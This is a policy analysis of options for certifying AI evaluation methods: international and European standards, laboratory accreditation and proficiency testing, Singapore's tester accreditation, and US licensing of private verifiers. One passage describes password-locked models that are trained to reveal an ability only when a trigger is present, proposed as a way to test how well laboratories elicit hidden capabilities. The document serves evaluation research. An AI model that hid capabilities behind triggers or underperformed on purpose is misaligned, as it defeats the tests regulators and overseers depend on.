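ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the published core of the 42119 series, is a 34-page technical specification that adapts an existing series on software testing. Testers identify the risks of an AI system and use them to choose among types of test, such as checks on data quality or model performance. A tester who follows the specification will have a record of each test and the reasons for it, but still has to choose the tasks and the passing score.

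The draft of Part 3 covers verification and validation, which it divides into mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation. It does not specify a single approach for all AI systems. Evaluation takes up about one page of the 18-page main text, and benchmarking has a two-page annex for information only. Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

Part 8 comes closest to certifying a method. Singapore proposed it in April 2026 to standardise benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Two Singaporean government agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, expect it to make results more reproducible and comparable, but their announcement doesn't mention pass marks. Part 2 describes Part 8 as giving requirements and guidance for systems that take a text prompt and return text. That scope would arguably exclude tests in which a model uses hacking tools over dozens of steps,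 which are among the tests regulators most need.

In the United States, NIST publishes guidance without an international ballot. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, as El Filali and Bedar explain, treats testing and evaluation as a core activity throughout a system's life, but it describes a process without setting performance criteria. NIST's newer guidance on evaluation, AI 800-2, is also voluntary. A company can follow either document and still leave a regulator unsure whether its evaluation was good enough.

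CEN and CENELEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. According to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, the committee has published 18 standards, including competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, and has 35 in development. In December 2024, a year after the listed due date, it published CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a 50-page technical report on ways to assess whether AI systems meet requirements. The report reviews existing practice and identifies gaps, and its passage on testing the most advanced general-purpose models is at most a page long.

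CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), goes further. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard adequately deals with a given vulnerability. These are performance criteria of a sort, but they apply to an AI system's own defences, not to tests of what a model could do to someone else's defences.

The JTC 21 report makes a respectable case for process standards in its discussion of medical software. Under the EU's old rules for medical devices, assessment firms wanted to examine a software maker's whole quality system, whichever route the maker took to qualify. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the best evidence of safety is how the company develops the software and monitors it after release. The same reasoning applies to a hospital's AI system. It is much less useful where an evaluation itself triggers a legal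 duty, because a well-run company can still produce an invalid score.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for its rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit assessment or policing. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published. The original deadline was April 2025, according to a Council of the EU timeline. In 2025 a new request replaced the first and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start.

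By February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards, and how the standards related to one another. By October 2025 CEN and CENELEC had decided to shorten the approval process. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public enquiry on a draft ended positively, they would skip the formal vote, and the drafters would deal with any comments in the next version. The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary.

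The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. It arrived about three years and five months after the original request and gives a presumption of conformity with only one article of the Act.

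Other drafts were well behind schedule. The cybersecurity draft went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its listed due date, and the catalogue lists January 2027 as its expected publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on record-keeping by AI systems, entered its enquiry more than 15 months late and has a publication date of 30 May 2027.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that legislators postponed the high-risk rules so that standards could be ready. The amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the rules for systems in sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products to 2 August 2028. If the record-keeping standard appears on its listed date, the Commission will have about six months to review and cite it before the first of these deadlines.

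Nothing in this record suggests that anyone slowed the work on purpose, but companies that wanted their duties to start later gained from every missed deadline, and some of them had staff on the committee. When a state institute misses a deadline, the companies it oversees don't usually get an extra 16 months before their duties start.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Article 55 therefore still requires the most advanced of these models to be evaluated under "standardised protocols", although no harmonised standard provides such a protocol. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which all concern high-risk systems, and nobody has asked JTC 21 to write the protocols that Article 55 requires.

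Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets providers of these models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they have another adequate means of compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission has endorsed a code for general-purpose models. The code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation falls far short of a certified method. Two providers could both claim to meet it with different budgets and tools, and the AI Office would have to judge their claims case by case. A harmonised standard would at least settle the question in advance for all providers.

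The Commission can also write technical rules itself, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption. Under Article 41 of the Act as adopted in 2024, it may do so for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems, but only once it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Without a request for a standard on Article 55, the Commission appears unable to use this power there. The simplest solution would be to request a standard on evaluating advanced models with a short deadline. If JTC 21 did not deliver in time, the Commission would gain the power to write the protocol itself.

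In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay to the high-risk standards but was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved deficient. In October 2026 it proposed a wider reform of standard-setting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the plan would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications may be used, and let companies rely on interim drafts and on the work of other standards organisations.

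### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that a few large companies dominate the writing of Europe's AI standards. In December 2024 it sent the European Commission several questions about the process. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) quotes the group's objection that the standards committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants, and replies that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting.

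The only membership figure in the Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman suggests the opposite. A questionnaire launched in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the reply doesn't give the number of respondents, and the results are on an online platform that requires a login. "Independents" could also include consultants with technology companies as clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. The platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission holds no official statistics, so an outsider can't tell who is right.

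The Commission defends the companies' presence on the grounds that drafting needs people who know the technology and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. Its own expert groups have conflict-of-interest rules, but applying them to JTC 21 would exclude anyone working for an AI provider. This is a fair argument for letting company staff draft, but a less convincing one for secrecy, since a committee could keep its industry experts and still publish their employers' names.

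Other interests are also represented. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but those sums cover standards in every field. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

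A certifier's independence should be easy to check in documents. JTC 21's is harder to check than that of AISI, whose funding and line of command are at least public. JTC 21's strength is that a company would have to persuade many national bodies to influence its decisions.

### Consensus without settled science

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, on matters of substance, from any important part of the interests concerned. Meeting this definition doesn't establish that a method measures what it is meant to measure, and a committee can meet it with a text too general for anyone to oppose. The process standards described above may partly result from this, though they may also just reflect a young field. AISI judged the science too immature for confident certification of whole systems, a problem that a committee vote would not have solved.

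A standards committee may also vote on questions that aren't scientific. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* reports that the Ombudsman's office noted the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights. National delegations have no electoral mandate to make those choices.

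A standard need only cover what specialists agree on. For the attack simulation with ten attempts per model, a standard could fix the token budget, require about 50 runs for models near the threshold and specify how to calculate the interval, and few statisticians would object. Whether a model should face extra duties when its interval straddles 50% is a different sort of question, and a committee that includes the developers' staff is poorly placed to settle it.

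### Keeping a standard up to date

The most damaging objection to standards bodies as certifiers is that they are too slow. The European Commission's October 2026 proposal aims to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. Even four years would be too slow, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT four years before the proposal. ISO usually takes three years, which would also be too slow, since AISI's short hacking tasks are already too easy for the strongest models. ISO reviews its published standards at least every five years, and revising one sooner requires another round of drafting and voting.

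One option is to divide the work between a standards body and a safety institute. The standard would cover what changes slowly, such as the statistics, the reporting and the rules on separating practice tasks from scored ones. The institute would maintain a register of approved tasks and replace tasks when models begin to score close to the maximum on them. This seems workable, and Part 8's emphasis on methodology leaves room for it. But the register would determine which models cross a legal line, so the institute would be the certifier in practice. A harmonised standard of this kind might also fail to meet the Commission's rule against leaving room for arbitrary choices.

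The other answer is to shorten the procedure, as CEN and CENELEC did in 2025. EN 18286 went from public enquiry to adoption in less than nine months. Under the shortcut, CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard with a flaw that a national member found during the enquiry, and promise to look at it again in the next version. That may be tolerable for a quality management system, but a flawed capability test with legal force could misclassify several generations of models before the next version appeared.

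## Accrediting the laboratory that runs the test

A standard is useful only if laboratories can follow it correctly. In most industries, national accreditation bodies check that they can. Britain's, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), judges testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, as its counterparts abroad do. That standard, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), covers organisations of any size that do testing, calibration or sampling, so METR, AISI or a start-up with ten staff could apply for accreditation.

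Accreditors are good candidates to certify AI evaluation methods. They already inspect methods, records and staff in fields such as food safety, and regulators abroad often accept their certificates. *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Australia's laboratory accreditor, NATA, argues that AI needs the same competence, impartiality, traceability and consistency, assessed by experienced practitioners. NATA would gain from a new market, but its argument has some merit because accreditors would mainly need assessors who understand AI, while a safety institute would have to build an inspection system from scratch.

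### How a laboratory earns accreditation

The laboratory first defines its scope, the list of activities for which it wants recognition. It may claim to meet the standard only for those activities, which can't include work it routinely contracts out. An evaluator accredited for short hacking tasks would therefore not be accredited to test whether a model deceives its users. *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, from the American accreditor IAS, contrasts accreditation with ISO 9001 certification, which mainly concerns how an organisation manages quality and doesn't establish technical competence in a specific test.

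*Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), which Luxembourg's accreditation office, OLAS, wrote for the laboratories it inspects, quotes the rules for choosing methods. A laboratory should preferably use a method published as an international, regional or national standard, and it then has to verify only that it can reach the required performance. If it designs its own method, modifies a standard one or uses one outside its intended scope, it must validate the method as thoroughly as the application requires. OLAS won't accredit a laboratory for an in-house method until the validation is complete. The Standards Council of Canada (2024) applies its validation requirements to laboratory activities regardless of field, so new fields get no exemption there.

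ISO/IEC defines validation as verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Similarly, a test designed for a chatbot's written answers would need new validation before anyone used it on an agent that can run programs.

To validate a method, a laboratory may compare its results with reference materials or other validated methods, vary the conditions to see how much the result changes, or take part in a comparison between laboratories. An AI evaluator could easily vary the prompts, the token budget or the model that grades the answers. The laboratory keeps the evidence in a validation file, which must conclude whether the method is fit for purpose. The accreditor's technical assessors may ask for the file before their visit or examine it on site.

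OLAS also expects the number of samples to suit the statistical conclusions. A laboratory may justify a small number by cost or time, but it must allow for that in its calculations. If a model completed a simulated network in three of only ten attempts, the laboratory would have to report the 30% completion rate and also the wide interval around it.

OLAS requires laboratories to estimate uncertainty for quantitative methods but not for qualitative ones, which give answers such as "present" or "absent". A laboratory that reported "the model can complete the attack" instead of a percentage might therefore not have to estimate uncertainty, so a regulator should ask for the percentage.

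When a laboratory states whether a result meets a limit, it also needs a decision rule, which sets out how uncertainty affects that statement. A law that said how to treat a 95% interval that straddles 50% would supply such a rule. If the law doesn't supply one, ISO/IEC 17025 leaves the laboratory to choose a rule and agree on it with the customer. The customer for an AI evaluation would often be the model's developer, so a law without a decision rule would let the developer help choose one.

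The standard's impartiality rules forbid a laboratory to let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work. The laboratory must keep looking for risks, including those that arise from its staff's relationships, and show how it removes or minimises any it finds. These rules are less strict than a requirement for independence. The drafters took their definition of impartiality from another standard and deleted "independence" from its list of related terms. A developer's own evaluation team could therefore in principle earn accreditation. Laboratories must also keep a customer's results confidential unless the customer agrees to release them or the law requires it, so a regulator would need a legal right to see unfavourable results.

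Assessors from the same technical field visit the laboratory, watch its staff work and question them. Checks continue after accreditation. NMSU's *Commitment to Quality* describes how a food safety laboratory at New Mexico State University takes part in outside proficiency tests, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, allows up to two years between visits, in which time a leading AI laboratory could release about a dozen models.

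Accreditors also assess one another under an arrangement set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, and those that pass accept each other's certificates. NMSU says that its American accreditation therefore helps its data to be accepted in other countries and reduces duplicate testing. No safety institute can offer this for AI yet, but a British regulator could accept a test done in Singapore without repeating it if accreditors in both countries had joined the arrangement for the relevant kind of AI testing.

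### What the certificate attests about a method

An accreditation certificate comes with a schedule of the tests it covers. For a standard method, accreditation means the laboratory has shown it can run the method to the required performance. For an in-house method, it means the laboratory has gathered validation evidence and concluded that the method suits a defined use, and that the assessors found this work adequate. With in-house methods, the accreditor therefore comes close to certifying the method.

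Accreditation does not establish that a method is fit for regulatory use, because the laboratory defines the use for which the method is validated. For example, if a laboratory validated a simulated attack for tracking trends, its certificate would not support a regulator's decision to impose safeguards. Each approval also applies to only one laboratory, so two competitors could hold accreditation for different versions of the same evaluation. The certificate also does not guarantee any single result or justify the legal threshold.

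*Question on Validation / Verification of methods*, from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, acknowledges that the definition of a standard method is very important, since a laboratory only has to verify methods that meet it. OLAS leaves the decision to its technical assessors and says that publication in a scientific journal can be enough. An AI benchmark might therefore qualify for this lighter check because a journal had published it, even though the journal's reviewers had not considered its legal use.

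The same guide describes a better arrangement, in which an independent body judges the method and the accreditor judges the laboratory. OLAS treats a method as standard if an independent body has validated it under ISO 16140-2, which covers methods in food microbiology, or an equivalent protocol. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar division for AI. A standards-setting body would define approved methods and acceptable ways to handle uncertainty, while validation institutions would run studies and share materials and protocols so that others could replicate the studies. They worry that a lucrative evaluation industry could reduce its work to streamlined checklists. Accreditation without separate validation might make this worse, because checklists are easy to audit.

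### Proficiency testing

Inspectors see only a sample of a laboratory's work. Proficiency testing checks its results more directly. An organiser gives several laboratories the same item to test and scores each of them against a reference value. ISO/IEC 17043 sets the requirements for organisers, and the usual score is

z = (result − reference value) ÷ allowed standard deviation.

The allowed standard deviation is the spread the organiser considers acceptable among competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action.

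Suppose the organiser gives every laboratory the same model and the same simulated network. The reference completion rate is 52%, and the allowed deviation is 8 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 30% would receive

z = (30 − 52) ÷ 8 = −2.75,

which is a warning. A result of 28% or lower would call for action. The laboratory would now look for a cause, such as a token budget set too low, a broken tool or a grader that rejected valid solutions.

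The laboratory might have done nothing wrong. With ten attempts and a true rate of 52%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 16 points, twice the allowance, so a laboratory that did everything correctly would receive a warning or worse about 35% of the time. It would take about 39 attempts to reduce the standard deviation to 8 points and about 156 to reduce it to 4.

The organiser would need many more runs than the laboratories. ISO 13528, which covers the statistics of proficiency testing, recommends keeping the uncertainty of the reference value below 0.3 times the allowed deviation, a limit of 2.4 points here. Meeting that limit with repeated runs would take about 430 of them. At the 100 million tokens per attempt that AISI allowed in its simulation, those runs could use 43 billion tokens, and the organiser would have to repeat them for the next model.

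A laboratory that reported 74% would get z = +2.75 and the same warning. In a water test, an overestimate is as much an error as an underestimate. But in a test of what a model can do at its best, the laboratory that got 74% may have written better prompts or built better tools, which would mean that the reference was too low. Laboratories that wanted to avoid warnings would then have a reason to put less effort into eliciting the model's best performance. An organiser could investigate high scores before judging them, and raise the reference value if the result held up.

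### Where a reference value could come from

If a chemist dissolves a weighed amount of lead in a litre of water, every competent laboratory should find that amount. ISO/IEC 17025 relies on such reference materials, with certified values and stated uncertainties. An AI model has no equivalent certified value, and its score depends on how the tester runs the test. According to *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, evaluators have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference came from the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and scores its answers.

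*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes flagging such conflicts when scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale, whether between two organisations or between two set-ups at the same one. The rule would flag the LLaMA scores, which differ by almost 15 points. But it doesn't establish which score is right, and it doesn't account for chance. With ten attempts, one extra success changes the score by 10 points, which is enough to raise a flag.

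The organiser could fix the whole set-up, including the model version, harness, prompts and token budget. The reference would then be a result such as "52% under these conditions", which any laboratory with the same materials could try to reproduce. This would catch laboratories that make mistakes, but it wouldn't test how well they choose elicitation methods, which is the hardest part of an evaluator's work. If the organiser left those choices open, it would need another way to find the right answer.

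Proficiency schemes in other fields often average the participants' results to get the reference value. With AI, that average would be too low if most laboratories underestimated the model's capabilities in the same way. An expert laboratory with a large budget could supply the value instead, and AISI is the obvious candidate in Britain. But AISI's elicitation still falls short of models' full capabilities. Every other laboratory's score would also depend on AISI's judgment, so AISI would in effect be the certifier even if an accreditor signed the certificates.

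Developers might be able to make something closer to a reference material. They could train a model to show a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password, measure that ability with the password, and send the model to laboratories without it. Each laboratory would then try to recover the hidden ability to the measured level. This would test elicitation directly. But an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one that ordinary testers have overlooked, so success on the artificial model might not carry over to real ones.

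Grading is easier to check, because the organiser can send every laboratory the same finished transcripts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic evaluators to the same 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer service requests. The benchmark's own scoring and a language model judge gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of the episodes. When the judge graded the same episode twice, its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. A laboratory that relied on such a judge could pass a repeatability check and still grade almost half the episodes differently from a laboratory that used the benchmark's scoring. Sending both laboratories the same transcripts would reveal the difference.

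The study used human reference labels to assess what each evaluator caught and missed. A proficiency scheme could use labels like these as reference values without running a model. The study also cites an independent study of 9,876 records from the same benchmark, in which language-model judges were poor at spotting failed episodes, scoring at most 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The labellers would still have to agree on what counts as success, so a careful organiser would publish how often they disagreed.

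### Singapore's accreditation of AI testers

Singapore already accredits companies that test AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government agency IMDA, announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and launched it on 14 October. When the foundation announced the programme, The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported that buyers had no clear definition of a qualified tester.

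Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors compare the testing services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit, which covers the main risks of applications built on language models, the tests for each risk and ways to interpret the results. They also look at the firm's track record, its finances, its capacity to do the work, and whether its declared business matches its abilities. Firms must show a commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal. The foundation charges no fees.

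The foundation says accreditation covers a documented scope of risks, which excludes emergent risks, differences in deployment, and risks from connecting an AI system to other companies' products. An assessment covers the system only as it was when tested. The firm that buys the test is still responsible for accepting any remaining risk. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

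The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* lists the first accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had expressed early interest in May, along with Advai and Ernst & Young. Those two may not have applied, so their absence from the list doesn't show that the programme rejects applicants.

Yearly renewal suits a fast-moving field better than a two-year gap between visits. On the day of the launch, IMDA also published a new starter kit for testing AI agents, which covers an agent's actions throughout a task as well as its final output. With yearly renewal, the foundation can require the skills for this kind of testing within a year. The foundation charges no fees, so it doesn't depend on applicants for income, although it wants the industry to grow and promises accredited firms introductions to potential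 customers.

The published criteria don't mention proficiency testing, measurement uncertainty or the validation of methods. The most closely related criterion is the comparison with IMDA's guidelines, so the quality of the methods depends largely on the quality of those guidelines. IMDA also proposed Part 8 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, which IMDA and EnterpriseSG describe as building partly on the same Starter Kit. IMDA wrote the guidelines, owns the body that accredits firms against them, and is promoting them as part of the basis for an international standard.

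Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, told The Straits Times in May that many testers only run open-source benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model break its rules. He called this a useful starting point but not enough, because a proper test has to fit the application, its connected tools and the threats it faces. His firm sells such tests, but if he is right, an accreditor would have to judge how well a firm designs new methods, which is harder than checking how well it follows an existing one.

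The cybersecurity industry has a similar scheme. CREST, a non-profit that represents security companies, launched an accreditation for security testing of AI in August 2026, according to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited* (2026). The ten firms the article lists earned a different certificate, for using AI responsibly when testing ordinary computer systems.

### Certificates for management systems

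Most accredited AI certification in Britain concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. UKAS first accredits a certification body using ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that audit management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for auditors of AI management systems. The certification body can then certify a company whose policies, responsibilities and risk procedures meet ISO/IEC 42001.

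UKAS gave the first such accreditation to the British Standards Institution. BSI (2025) announced it on 17 November 2025, along with one from the Dutch accreditor. UKAS has since accredited another British certifier, ISOQAR, according to EW News. The Singapore Accreditation Council, a different body from the AI Verify Foundation, runs its own programme for ISO/IEC 42001.

In its announcement, BSI describes a rush of firms advertising AI audits and warns of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers. The concern is reasonable, although BSI sells the accredited alternative and is Britain's member of ISO. An accredited certificate shows that a competent outsider has examined how a company governs AI, but not that the company's evaluations are valid.

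### Britain's decision to start with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, considered how to improve private AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and reporting on them. It described a market of over 524 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024, whose quality was unclear. Some certifications existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

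The roadmap compared three routes to better quality.

| Route | What it would approve | Main attraction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills | Buyers could see that a firm's staff were qualified | Needs training and qualifications that don't yet exist |
| Process certification | An assurance process, such as a bias audit | More consistent services between firms | Practice unsettled, and certification slow and costly |
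| Accreditation | A firm's competence | A recognised mark that could help firms to sell abroad | Too few standards to accredit against |

Process certification comes closest to certifying an evaluation method, but the government's main objection to it applies equally to AI evaluations. Best practice was still emerging, so the government warned that certifying processes "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Buyers would take the certificate to mean that experts had agreed on how to do the test. Certification would also make it harder for firms to update their methods. The roadmap compared process certification with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and many firms stay away because of the cost.

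The government judged that professional certification had the most potential in the near term, partly because demand was growing and British cybersecurity offered a model. The UK Cyber Security Council has a framework for assessing people's competence across that field's specialisms. Certification could start with AI auditing, the most mature part of the assurance market. The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, so it planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills involved.

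Certifying people first avoids locking in a poor method, but a lack of expert consensus would still be a problem. An examiner who certifies a specialist in capability testing has to decide what counts as good elicitation or an adequate number of runs. If experts disagree, the examiner must either choose a side or leave the question out. The roadmap's other reason for waiting, the shortage of standards, would also weaken as standards bodies filled the gaps.

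A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, is now doing the preparatory work. It launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its first-year tasks as the code of ethics, the skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. The government set these tasks in 2025, and the announcement reports no finished work on any of them.

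techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group, which includes companies that build AI. Their practical knowledge is useful for a skills framework. It would be less appropriate for them to decide which evaluation methods are strict enough for use on their own products, and nobody has given the consortium that job. The part most relevant to evaluation methods is a separate strand of measurement work led by AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. If Britain ever established reference values for AI tests, these two bodies would be natural places to develop them.

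### Compulsory accreditation in forensic science

England and Wales require accreditation for much of their forensic science. The Forensic Science Regulator, a public official who sets quality standards for scientific evidence in criminal cases, spent years asking providers to seek accreditation without the legal power to require it. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the Regulator that power, and a statutory code took effect on 2 October 2023. The code states which forensic activities need accreditation, which for most laboratory work means ISO/IEC 17025. It doesn't yet apply to some of the activities it defines.

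The Regulator sets the standard of proof rather than leaving it to the accreditor. Its validation rules require a provider to first establish what the people who will rely on the result need from it, and UKAS then checks the provider against those rules. An AI regulator could likewise set the purpose and the acceptable error rate itself, and ask accreditors to confirm that each laboratory meets both.

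The system took a long time to build. Many police forces missed the Regulator's October 2017 deadline for digital forensics, which includes extracting evidence from phones. Practitioners objected that devices and software change faster than a laboratory can revalidate its methods. AI evaluators could make the same objection with more justification, since models and tests change every few months.

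Cost was another complaint, partly because an accreditation scope consists of individual tests. A provider has to pay for validation, assessors' time and proficiency tests for each one, however few cases use it. Small firms and lone experts have less work to spread these costs over. A similar rule for AI could drive out some of the few dozen specialist evaluators worldwide and leave the work to large consultancies with less expertise in dangerous capabilities.

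The best-known failure in this field occurred at Randox Testing Services, a toxicology laboratory in Manchester. In 2017 police began investigating suspected data manipulation there, which cast doubt on more than 10,000 cases, most of them traffic offences such as drug-driving. Courts later quashed dozens of convictions. Whether the case counts against accreditation depends on whether Randox's schedule, the list of tests for which it was accredited, covered the affected drug tests at the time. If it did, assessment and surveillance failed to protect the courts. If it did not, the case is a better argument for making accreditation compulsory.

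Either way, inspectors who rely on a laboratory's records would struggle to catch someone who falsifies them. Outsiders could check Randox's work because stored samples were available for retesting. To check an AI laboratory's work in the same way, a regulator would need the exact checkpoint, the harness and the full logs. Developers routinely replace checkpoints, so the law would have to require them to keep every version that had undergone a regulatory test.

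## Licensing private verifiers

Under a licensing scheme, a government sets the outcome it wants, or the qualifications a verifier needs, and licenses private firms to assess AI developers. American legislators call such a firm an independent verification organisation (IVO). These firms largely choose their own evaluation methods, whereas an accreditor usually inspects a laboratory against a standard that another body wrote.

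A firm typically applies by describing its staff, its sources of income and the methods it intends to use. Once it has a licence, developers can hire it, voluntarily or because a law requires an assessment. The firm examines the developer's models and records and reports what it finds. The licensing office can later suspend or revoke the licence. The office certifies a firm's methods if it examines them closely before granting the licence, but if it checks only the firm's staff and finances, the firm in effect certifies its own methods.

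### The case for letting verifiers choose

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an arrangement of this kind, which they called "regulatory markets". They argued that legislators and regulators lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies to account. Under their proposal, governments would set the goals and require companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete to find better ways of meeting those goals.

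The argument suits AI evaluation because nobody has settled on the right methods. A licensed firm that found its hacking tasks had become too easy could replace them within weeks, without waiting for national standards bodies to vote. Several firms using different methods would also be less likely to share a flaw, whereas a mistake in a single official test would affect every model tested with it.

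California's SB 813 was the first state law in the United States to set up such a framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written before the bill passed, quotes the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wanted standards from "independent, third-party experts and academics who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology". It also quotes Anthropic's 2024 argument that it wasn't obvious what AI systems should be assessed against, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype regime and study the evidence it produced. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing by a qualified third party, which would apply to Anthropic too, for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.

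Private verifiers might also test systems that a safety institute can't. Kalkar and colleagues quote a 2026 paper by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, which describes a gap "where the state cannot test and the deployer will not". A government institute with a few hundred staff could hardly examine every AI tutor and recruitment tool. Respondents to Smith, McKenzie and Jones's survey found independent verification organizations (IVOs) useful mainly for high-risk uses, and rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

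Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813 and campaigns for IVOs, reported in 2025 that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. This is evidence that the idea is popular, but it has little bearing on whether verifiers would choose sound methods, which depends on how carefully someone checks their choices.

### Who judges the methods under each law

State and federal proposals differ widely on this question. The entries for Illinois, Connecticut and Ohio come from the survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

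| Law or bill | Who admits the verifier | Test for its methods | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | Ability to identify metrics and methods, with fuller criteria due by 2028 | None |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Same agency, through a register | None in the official summary | None in the official summary |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Nobody named | Auditor must be "competent" | Yearly audit from 2028 |
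| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Department of Consumer Protection | None listed, but the state sets the standards for risk and harm | None; a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Attorney General | Methods rigorous enough for the risks the verifier chooses to assess | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed, federal) | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Every element of the verifier's plan must be "adequate" | Assessment at least every six months for the largest developers |

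CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the California law as enacted in September 2026. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment. It doesn't have to decide whether the methods give valid or reliable results. The agency could add such a test, because the statute sets only the minimum that the agency must consider. It has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria. The Office of Sen. McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, promises requirements to ensure that verifiers "use credible methodologies", but the statute doesn't define a credible method.

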